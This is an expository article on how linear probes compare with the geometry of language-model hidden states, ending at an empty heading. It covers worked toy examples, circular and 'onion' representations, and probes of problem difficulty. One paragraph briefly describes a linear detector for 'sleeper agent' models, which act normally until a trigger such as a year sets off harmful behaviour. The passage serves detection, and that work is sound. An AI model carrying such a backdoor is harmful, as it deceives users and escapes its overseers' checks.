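# Linear probes and nonlinear structure: when the geometry of a model's hidden states differs from what a linear readout can decode

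## Hidden states, linear probes and the question of geometry

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word or the difficulty of a programming problem. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes under that name for image classifiers, and they are now a standard tool for studying language models. A probe's score measures only how well a weighted sum of the network's activations tracks the property, and the same activations can have structure that no weighted sum captures. Researchers who study the shape, or geometry, of those activations can therefore find a difference between two models that linear probes do not detect.

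### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a small neural network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

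Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

The vector h_ℓ at one token position is the hidden state at that layer and position. It equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) compares models with 28 to 64 layers. A hidden state in these models consists of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, so it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

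After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token adds a hidden state at every layer. At any one layer, the successive hidden states form a path through the space, called the trajectory of the generation.

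Most language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and developers then train them further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and suitable responses to teach a model to follow users' instructions. Reasoning training also teaches the model to generate a chain of thought, a written sequence of intermediate steps, before it responds. The architecture can stay the same. Instruction-tuned models often write out some working too, but reasoning-trained models tend to write far more of it on hard problems. Gjølbye and colleagues studied trajectories because we can't tell from a longer text whether the model is carrying on the same process for more steps or following a different internal path.

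### What a linear probe computes

For a hidden state h, a linear probe predicts

ŷ = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The dot product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model on items with known labels, stores the hidden states, and chooses w and b so that the predictions come close to the labels. If the label is a category, a further function turns the weighted sum into probabilities. Fitting the probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed in many locations to measure the temperature at the same time.

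Geometrically, the weights w in the formula define one direction in the space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. Two hidden states that differ only at right angles to w get the same prediction, however far apart they are. If the probe is fitted to single hidden states, its predictions also don't depend on the path the model took through them.

Fitting several thousand weights to a few hundred labeled problems is risky, because with so many weights a probe can match almost any set of labels, including random ones. Ridge regression reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large weights. It chooses w and b to minimize

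Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of item i and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink toward zero and the predictions move toward the average label. For any λ above zero there is exactly one best solution, so two researchers with the same data and the same λ will get the same probe.

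Three scores recur in this literature. R² is the share of the variation in a numerical label that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that on new items scores below 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no labels and is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 expected by chance. It ignores the size of the differences, so predictions that are in the right order but bunched too closely together have a perfect Spearman correlation but a lower R².

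### Why researchers prefer linear probes

One reason to use linear probes comes from the structure of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, which computes many weighted sums at once. If a linear probe can pick up a signal, the next layer can in principle do so in a single step. Neuroscientists reason similarly about the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain that linear decodability indicates that a downstream neuron with enough input from the activity pattern could read out the information, which researchers sometimes call "explicit".

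In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that if a transformer component reads a feature through a linear map, the information about that feature must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem covers only features that a linear map already recovers, and it does not show that a model must pass on everything it needs in that form. An MLP applies a nonlinear function after its first matrix, so it can also respond to curved relations. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer, and in some runs it solved an arithmetic task on which a linear probe mostly failed.

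The other reason is that a powerful probe with enough labeled data may learn to solve the task on its own, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by assigning random labels to words, so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as MLP probes but had a larger gap between their accuracy on the real task and on the random one. A linear probe is therefore less likely to solve the task on its own, although with several thousand weights it can still overfit.

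Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews an argument against preferring simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to know how much information a representation holds should use the most complex probe available, since a weaker one will underestimate it. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because simple probes give a better idea of which information is easy to extract. Belinkov also notes that a few studies found higher scores with complex probes but the same ranking of the representations they compared. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who compares two models with linear probes alone, but Belinkov calls the evidence somewhat anecdotal, and the ranking can flip under other measures.

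### The linear representation hypothesis

The success of linear probes has encouraged a broader claim. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. A hidden state is then roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

If this is right, projecting a hidden state onto the direction φ₁ measures how strongly the first concept is present, and adding more of φ₁ to it should shift the model's behavior toward that concept.

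Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions. Several studies have found counterexamples to it, including a circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models. The weak version holds that only some features are linear directions. Plenty of evidence supports it, but it is very hard to refute because a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover a failed case. Barez and colleagues similarly treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

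Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis of linear representation with specific claims that each name the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs. One of their examples shows how much the definition of the feature can matter. Researchers trained a language model on Othello moves, then fitted linear probes for the state of the board. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99 percent. The low accuracy came from choosing the wrong label, but on its own it might have looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. "Difficulty" is open to the same problem, since one can define it by human ratings or by how often models fail.

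The choice of layer also matters, for reasons nobody has fully explained. The main theoretical results that predict linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the model scores the next token, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. These results therefore give only weak support for linear probes of the middle layers.

### Present, decodable and used

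Three claims about hidden states are easy to confuse: that they contain information about a property, that a linear probe can decode that information, and that the model uses it.

The weakest claim is that information about a property is present, which requires only that the hidden states vary systematically with the property, however complicated the relationship. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, presented as raw computer code and as an ordinary picture. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. They also cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that a layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layer before it. Yet in the image classifiers they studied, probes on deeper layers predicted the labels better. Since the amount of information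 could not have increased, it must have become easier for a linear classifier to use.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information as how much a signal reduces uncertainty for a given family of predictors. The choice of predictors matters because an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is of no use to an opponent who cannot decrypt it. With no limit on the predictors, their measure equals mutual information, and under suitable restrictions it becomes R². "Linearly decodable" is also relative to a family of predictors, since it means that some weighted sum predicts the label well enough on a given set of inputs. A low score does not show whether the information is missing or has a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

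A probe can't show whether the model uses the decoded information, because probing doesn't test how the model gets from the hidden state to its output. Some of the information may be left over from earlier layers. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change or remove the relevant part of the hidden state and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a test on a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Linear probes decoded many task variables from the network's internal states, but removing the directions the probes had found had about as much effect as removing random directions.

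A linear probe can decode information that a model's answers don't express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, using pairs of questions that reverse cause and effect. The hidden states can encode the direction of causation even when the answers don't reflect it. A model may also use information that a linear probe can't decode, since an MLP can act on a nonlinear signal.

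Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, sets off a harmful behavior. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Someone who only wants an alarm doesn't need to know whether the model relies on the direction that the detector measures, but someone who wants to explain how the model works does.

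In a 2026 study, Gjølbye and colleagues found that on programming problems, the shape of the trajectory tracked difficulty more closely in reasoning-trained models than in matched instruction-tuned ones. Linear probes could decode difficulty from both kinds of model, but they showed no matching advantage for the reasoning-trained ones.

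## How a shape can carry information that a linear readout misses

A linear probe and a shape statistic can give different results for the same model because they are different functions of its hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, or in an average of several, whereas a shape statistic depends on the distances between many states. For example, directness is the straight-line distance from the start of a trajectory to its end, divided by the length of the path between them. Difficulty can affect such distances without affecting the weighted sums available to a probe. The worked examples below show how, using made-up hidden states of one or two numbers instead of several thousand.

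### Distance from the center

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, x and y, and a researcher has labeled eight problems 0 for easy or 1 for hard. The hidden states for the easy problems are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Those for the hard problems are twice as far from the origin, at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2).

Every item has another item with the same label directly opposite it, so neither x nor y correlates with difficulty. Linear regression sets both weights to zero and predicts 0.5 for every item, which gives an R² of 0. But the squared distance from the center, x² + y², is 1 for every easy item and 4 for every hard one, so the formula (x² + y² − 1)/3 reproduces the labels exactly.

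A linear classifier can beat chance even when R² is 0. A rule that calls an item hard whenever x + y is above 1.5 correctly classifies (2, 0), (0, 2) and all four easy items. That is six out of eight, and no straight line does better. The AUROC of x + y is still 0.5, because two of the hard items have the highest scores and the other two have the lowest. One researcher could therefore report 75 percent accuracy on these eight points while another reported no linear signal. The result also depends on the fitting method. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, would set both weights to zero here and fail to find this rule.

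The choice of problems also affects the result, because a narrow set can show a linear relation that disappears in a broader one. If the researcher had only the four items without negative coordinates, x + y − 1 would equal the label and R² would be 1.

This would happen in a language model only if hard problems pushed the hidden state away from its average in different directions for different problems. Hard graph problems might move it one way and hard string problems another. A nonlinear probe could detect that with enough data. Gjølbye and colleagues note that their linear probe results do not rule out a nonlinear representation of difficulty. A later layer could also make the information linearly decodable. If an MLP computed x² + y² and added the result to the hidden state as a third coordinate, a linear probe on the next layer would score perfectly.

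### The order of the states

Now take two trajectories in which each hidden state is a single number:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3

0 → 2 → 1 → 3

The trajectories 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 2, 1, 3 contain the same four states in a different order, so they have the same first state, last state and mean (1.5). They differ in directness, which is the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path. The first has steps of length 1, 1 and 1, so its directness is 3/3 = 1. The second has steps of length 2, 1 and 2, so its directness is 3/5 = 0.6. A linear probe on the first state, the last state or the mean gives both trajectories the same prediction. A nonlinear probe can't distinguish them either, because any function gives the same output for the same input.

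A small extension of this example reproduces the pattern that Gjølbye and colleagues found. Imagine that a baseline model and a reasoning-trained model each solve one easy and one hard problem, and that every solution has the same number of tokens:

| Model | Problem | Trajectory | Mean | Last state | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Easy | 0 → 2 → 1 → 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Baseline | Hard | 0 → 4 → 2 → 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
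| Reasoning-trained | Easy | 0 → 2 → 1 → 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning-trained | Hard | 0 → 2 → 4 → 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

A linear probe on the mean or the last state separates the easy problem from the hard one equally well in both models, but directness rises with difficulty only in the reasoning-trained model. A probe on the second state, however, would work for the baseline and fail for the reasoning-trained model, where both problems have the value 2.

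A linear probe that receives all four states in order can distinguish the two trajectories at the start of this example, but it fails once we add their mirror images, 0 → −1 → −2 → −3 and 0 → −2 → −1 → −3. Mirroring a path leaves its directness unchanged because the distances between states stay the same. It also reverses the sign of every state, and therefore of any weighted sum of the states. At each position, the states now average zero among the direct paths and also among the indirect ones, so linear regression on the full sequence predicts directness with an R² of 0.

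A linear probe can also detect differences that directness misses, because directness does not depend on a path's position, size or direction. The trajectories 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 and 10 → 11 → 12 → 13 have the same directness, but a linear probe on any single state can tell them apart. If difficulty only shifted whole trajectories to a different part of the space, linear probes would detect it and directness would not.

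In a real transformer, the last state could still contain information about the path, because the model could in principle use attention to compute something about its trajectory and store the result in a later state. The examples show only that the last state need not contain this information.

The main probes in the programming study had even less information. They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which may help determine the path that follows but comes before the model has generated anything. Gjølbye and colleagues call the probe score and the difficulty coupling "different estimands", meaning that they estimate different quantities.

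### Averaging over attempts

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can produce a different solution each time it tries a problem. In most of their analyses, Gjølbye and colleagues used five attempts per problem. Before fitting the probes, they averaged the hidden states over attempts so that each problem contributed one row of data. This keeps near-copies of one problem from counting as separate evidence, but it can also discard information.

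Suppose two attempts at an easy problem lead to the states −1 and +1, and two attempts at a hard problem lead to −3 and +3, which are three times as far apart. Both averages are 0, so no probe fitted to the averages, even a nonlinear one, can distinguish the problems. A linear probe fitted to the individual attempts would still fail, because the states are symmetric around zero. A nonlinear probe could square the states and get 1 for the easy problem and 9 for the hard one.

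Real attempts would not cancel exactly. With five random attempts, chance would still scatter the averages for hard problems more widely than those for easy ones, and a nonlinear probe might detect the difference. More attempts would make the difference smaller.

The shape statistics avoid the problem because Gjølbye and colleagues computed directness for each attempt and then averaged the results. For example, if one attempt follows 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 and another follows 0 → −1 → −2 → −3, each has a directness of 1, so the average is also 1. Averaging the states first would give 0 → 0 → 0 → 0, a path with no length, so its directness is undefined.

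Averaging hidden states across attempts should lose nothing at the last prompt token, because every attempt starts from the same prompt and the model computes the same state there each time. Averaging loses information when a researcher uses states from later in the generation, after the attempts have diverged.

### Circles and onions in trained networks

Trained networks contain curved representations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The months form another circle. To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly.

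The researchers then fitted a linear map from the hidden state, reduced to its five main directions of variation, to the two coordinates of a circle:

cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7)

where α is the number of the day. They moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with the average over prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire hidden state from a prompt about the other day. A circle can also exist in a model that can't do the task. GPT-2 has one and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

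A linear probe can read the circle, even though it isn't one-dimensional, because each coordinate in the experiment is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. How much the probe can recover depends on the label. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, linear regression recovers the cosine and the sine exactly. For the day number, from 0 to 6, its R² is only 0.66, because days 6 and 0 are neighbors on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. A straight line can separate any single day or run of consecutive days from the others, but it can't separate every second day from the rest.

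Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, which earlier work had combined. Behaving linearly means roughly that features add together and grow in proportion to their intensity. A circle can satisfy the second claim without the first, and Engels and colleagues accept this distinction. Chris Olah adds in the notes that a property chosen in advance, as in probing, still corresponds to a direction. On the circle, this is true of "Tuesday" but not of the day number.

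Difficulty runs from low to high without returning to its starting point, so a full circle would be a strange way to represent it. If the hidden states were instead spread evenly along half a circle, with difficulty increasing along the arc, linear regression would still reach an R² of about 0.99. A curve is therefore a weak explanation for a poor linear score unless it bends back on itself.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a much harder case for linear probes in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which update a single hidden state as each token arrives, to memorize up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred in the sequence, and encoded its position in the size of the vector along that direction.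 Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because a decoder has to remove the largest layer to reach the next.

A version with two symbols, +1 and −1, and three positions shows how this works. Let each symbol have 0.4 times the weight of the one before it, a ratio that Csordás and colleagues use in a toy model of their own:

h = s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.16s₃

The sequence +1, −1, −1 gives h = 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. Since h is positive, the first symbol must be +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second symbol is −1. Subtracting its contribution of −0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also −1. The same procedure decodes all eight possible sequences.

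A linear probe has to recover each symbol from h in one step. Over the eight sequences, its R² is 0.84 for the first symbol, 0.13 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The third symbol alternates between +1 and −1 as h goes from its largest value to its smallest, so no single threshold on h comes close to separating the two.

In the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues compared a linear probe, an MLP probe and a probe designed to remove one layer at a time. The table gives their accuracy at decoding the sequence from the final hidden state:

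| Numbers in the hidden state | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The MLP probe's failure at the smallest size in the table shows a general risk of nonlinear probes. An MLP can fit many curved relations, but it may not learn the right one from the available data. Csordás and colleagues could also change individual symbols in the network's output by editing the layers. These edits worked 87 percent of the time at size 64, compared with 1 percent for the better of two methods that assumed linear representations.

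The linear probe's accuracy depended on feedback as well as size. When a network repeats the sequence, it normally receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input, which lets it remove that symbol's layer. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks without this feedback. At size 64, both kinds repeated at least 97 percent of sequences correctly, but the linear probe's accuracy was 1 percent with feedback and 89 percent without it.

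These networks were tiny and learned a single artificial task. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop similar representations, but they did not test any. Onion representations also suit only tasks that recall items in a fixed order. The evidence for curves in transformers is broader. Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis lists spiral arrangements of numbers in three language models and of the chemical elements in a fourth.

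Another study found signs of curvature without looking for a particular feature. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured the dimension of language models' hidden states, using one state per sentence. An estimate based on each point's nearest neighbors, which allows for curvature, gave a dimension of around 10. In large models, it took thousands of straight directions to account for 99 percent of the variance. A ten-dimensional surface can spread over many more dimensions if it bends, as a two-dimensional sheet of paper takes up three when crumpled.

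In fully trained models, the curved dimension reflected how many independent choices of meaning went into the sentences, while the linear dimension reflected the superficial variety of the words. Geometric and linear measures of the same hidden states can therefore respond to different properties of the text.

### Why geometry and linear decoding usually agree

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several popular measures of geometric similarity between networks also measure how well the networks' linear readouts agree.

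Their setup starts with the same M items and two networks. A matrix X contains one hidden state per item from the first network, and Y contains one per item from the second. Now choose a list of labels z, with one label for each item, and fit the best linear readout of z from each network, with a penalty that limits the weights. Multiplying the two networks' predictions item by item and adding up the results gives a measure of agreement:

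zᵀ K_X K_Y z

Here K_X is a table of how similar each pair of items is in the first network, adjusted for the penalty, and K_Y is the corresponding table for the second.

The agreement between the optimal linear readouts depends on the labels, so Harvey and colleagues average it over random labels that have equal variance and are uncorrelated across items. The average is the trace of K_X K_Y, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. With a simple penalty on squared weights, and after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, this average is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers had adopted CKA largely because rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the hidden states leaves it unchanged.

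A second result concerns the Procrustes distance. To compute it, one rotates and reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the distance that remains. Let P be this distance after a suitable normalization, and E the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts. With the total size of each similarity table set to 1, Harvey and colleagues' bounds are

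P⁴ / R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, roughly the number of dimensions over which the two similarity tables differ. Under this normalization, R is at least 2.

If P is small, the average readout difference E must be small too, so two networks with nearly the same shape have nearly the same linear readouts. The converse holds only when R is low. When P² = 1, half of its largest possible value, E lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for R = 2, but between 0.01 and 0.03 for R = 100. At R = 100, the clouds have clearly different shapes, but the difference is spread so thinly that a typical linear readout barely changes.

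Even a large average difference between two networks' readouts would not show that their readouts of difficulty differ, because difficulty is only one of the possible labels. The networks might give different readouts for most labels and similar ones for difficulty, or the reverse. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst cases over all labels, and suggest using fixed sets of labels for particular comparisons.

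The more basic limitation for the programming study is that these results concern clouds of points, with one point per item. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) uses "geometry" in the same sense, defining it by the distances between the response patterns for every pair of stimuli. It explains that these distances capture what both linear and nonlinear decoders can extract. But if the response pattern for an item is its last hidden state, the distances don't involve any earlier states.

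Suppose that one network follows 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 on some problem and another follows 0 → 2 → 1 → 3, and that they also reach identical last states on all other problems. If X and Y contain the last states, the matrices are equal. The Procrustes distance is then 0, CKA is 1 and every linear readout gives the same outputs for both networks, but directness on that problem is 1 in the first network and 0.6 in the second. The same is true if the matrices contain the mean states instead, so no theorem about X and Y alone can limit how much the networks differ in directness.

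A researcher could instead apply these measures to a single trajectory, with one row for each token position. The distances between rows would determine directness, because path length is the sum of the distances between neighboring rows and displacement is the distance between the first and last rows. But the labels in the theorem would have to vary from token to token, as the step number does. Difficulty is constant within a trajectory, so a linear readout would have no variation to predict.

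### Equal decodability with unequal shares of variance

Even within a cloud of points, a feature's effect on the geometry can be out of proportion to how well a probe decodes it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this with small networks trained to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. After training, the networks output both features perfectly on new inputs. The last step in each network was a linear classification, so both features were linearly decodable from the layer before it.

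The researchers then measured how much of the variance in that layer each feature explained. They used a regression that predicts the hidden state from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard feature around 5 percent. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible.

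For example, suppose the hidden states are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the sign of the first number encodes one feature and the sign of the second encodes another. A linear probe can decode both features without error, but the first feature accounts for 90 percent of the variance and the second for 10 percent. Changing the first feature moves the state by 6, while changing the second moves it by 2.

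A penalty on large weights can make the smaller feature look less decodable than it is. With labels of +1 and −1 and λ = 4, ridge regression predicts ±0.9 for the first feature and ±0.5 for the second. Every prediction has the right sign, but R² is 0.99 for the first feature and 0.75 for the second. This difference disappears as λ approaches zero. A gap in R² between two models may therefore partly reflect how strongly each represents the feature.

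Part of the imbalance in the trained networks arose because they learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard feature beforehand reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Another part arose because the hard feature can be computed in many ways, and the intermediate results can take up variance that a regression on the final answer misses. In the 2024 study, the imbalance disappeared when the networks were trained on the hard feature first and the analysis also counted the variance from all patterns of that feature's four inputs.

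The imbalance can mislead comparisons between networks. The 2025 paper used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between items in one network with the distances between the same items in another. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature, even though the first network computed both.

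Geometry can also change while decodability stays near its maximum. In the 2024 experiments, a linear probe could decode the easy feature with at least 98 percent accuracy before any training. The networks learned to output it almost at once, but the feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially fast while they were learning the hard feature.

These experiments measured point clouds, but the strength of a feature also affects trajectories. Suppose a path in two dimensions goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 0). Each step has length √2, so directness is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71. If the second coordinate is three times as large, the middle state is (1, 3), each step has length √10, and directness falls to about 0.32. The first and last states are unchanged, so a probe on either gives the same predictions.

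If reasoning training reduced such swings mainly on hard problems, directness would start to track difficulty even though a probe could decode no more from the endpoints than before. This is one possible explanation for the result on programming problems, but Gjølbye and colleagues leave the cause open.

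## What linear and nonlinear probes read about problem difficulty

Linear probes predict how difficult a problem is for people much better than how difficult it is for the model, measured by how often the model will solve it. A nonlinear probe, such as an MLP, could in principle find information that a linear one misses. However, the few tests on difficulty have given conflicting results, partly because an MLP needs more labeled problems than researchers usually have.

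### Three definitions of difficulty

Human difficulty ratings come from the results of people who attempted the problems. One source is E2H-AMC, a set of about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for secondary school students. Each problem has a score from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The scores are based on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability from the same set of answers. Codeforces, a programming contest website, rates its problems from contest results.

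A model's success rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that end in a correct answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran small Qwen models 50 times on each problem and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, five times. Five attempts give only a rough estimate, so problems with different true success rates often get the same score. For example, a model with a 90 percent chance of solving a problem gets all five attempts right 59 percent of the time, and a model with a 95 percent chance does so 77 percent of the time. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used yes-or-no labels, including majority vote, which records whether the most common answer from five attempts is correct.

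Researchers can also estimate difficulty by pooling the results of many models. A pooled score is less noisy than one model's success rate and puts every model's results on a common scale. But a problem that most models fail may be easy for the one under study.

### The Rasch model

Gjølbye and colleagues used a pooled score in their study of trajectories. They calculated it with the Rasch model, one of the simplest models in item response theory:

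P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference between them into a probability, which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty.

For example, Gjølbye and colleagues estimated a programming ability of 0.82 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning-trained model, and −1.89 for its matched baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On a problem of difficulty 0, the Rasch model gives QwQ-32B a success rate of σ(0.82) = 69 percent and the baseline σ(−1.89) = 13 percent. On a problem of difficulty 2, the rates fall to 24 percent and 2 percent. On both problems, QwQ-32B's odds of success are about 15 times those of the baseline. The Rasch model assumes that this ratio is the same for every problem, so it can't represent a problem that suits one model unusually well.

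Gjølbye and colleagues fit the abilities and difficulties by running 32 models on 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If each model makes the same number of attempts at every problem, ranking the problems by b is the same as ranking them by the total number of correct attempts. Every model failed every attempt at 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the mathematics problems. The data put no upper limit on how hard these problems are, so their difficulty scores follow a convention.

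The ranking hardly depends on any single model. When Gjølbye and colleagues left out one model at a time and refitted the scores, the new rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.99 with the original. Correlations with outside labels were much lower: 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with the five difficulty levels of the mathematics problems, and 0.56 with the number of conditions in the satisfiability problems. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore interpret their score as "model-pooled difficulty". A probe that ranked the programming problems exactly by Codeforces rating would have a correlation of only 0.55 with this score, so a probe that predicts human difficulty well may not predict model-pooled difficulty well.

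### Linear probes on each kind of difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to hidden states from near the end of the prompt in 60 models. They drew 500 problems from each of their mathematics datasets and measured Spearman correlations on held-out items. At the best layer and token position of the best model, the correlation with human difficulty was 0.88 on AMC and 0.81 on Codeforces. The correlation was only 0.58 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems whose difficulty scores came from the results of many language models.

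Probes scored better on larger models. According to the power laws that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted, a model ten times larger closes about 14 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation on Codeforces, 10 percent on AMC and 5 percent on GSM8K. They also tracked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during reinforcement learning on mathematics and found that probes for human difficulty improved while probes for the model-based GSM8K scores got worse.

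These results suggest that hidden states represent how hard a problem is for humans more clearly than how hard it is for models. But the AMC and GSM8K scores come from different problems as well as different labels, and grade-school problems may be harder to rank by difficulty than competition problems.

Lugoloobi and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their 2026 study by using the same AMC problems for both labels. They fitted each probe on 640 problems, chose its settings on another 160 and tested it once on 2,975. The table shows Spearman correlations on the test problems. The TF-IDF baseline uses only the words of the prompt.

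| Model | Human difficulty, linear probe | Human difficulty, TF-IDF | Own success rate, linear probe | Own success rate, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

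Human difficulty was easier to decode in every case, so the difference between the two labels does not come from the choice of problems. The difference may still come partly from noise in the success rates, especially for GPT-OSS-20B, which had five attempts per problem.

A probe for a model's own success is still useful. At all three effort levels, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote failures better than human difficulty scores did. Hidden states therefore contain information about that model's chance of success that human difficulty scores do not.

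In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) found similar results for human difficulty ratings on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems. Linear probes on the last prompt token reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also applied the probe during the responses of one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The predicted difficulty stayed roughly level for most of the response and dropped at the end, when the model had finished its solution.

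### How much the words alone can predict

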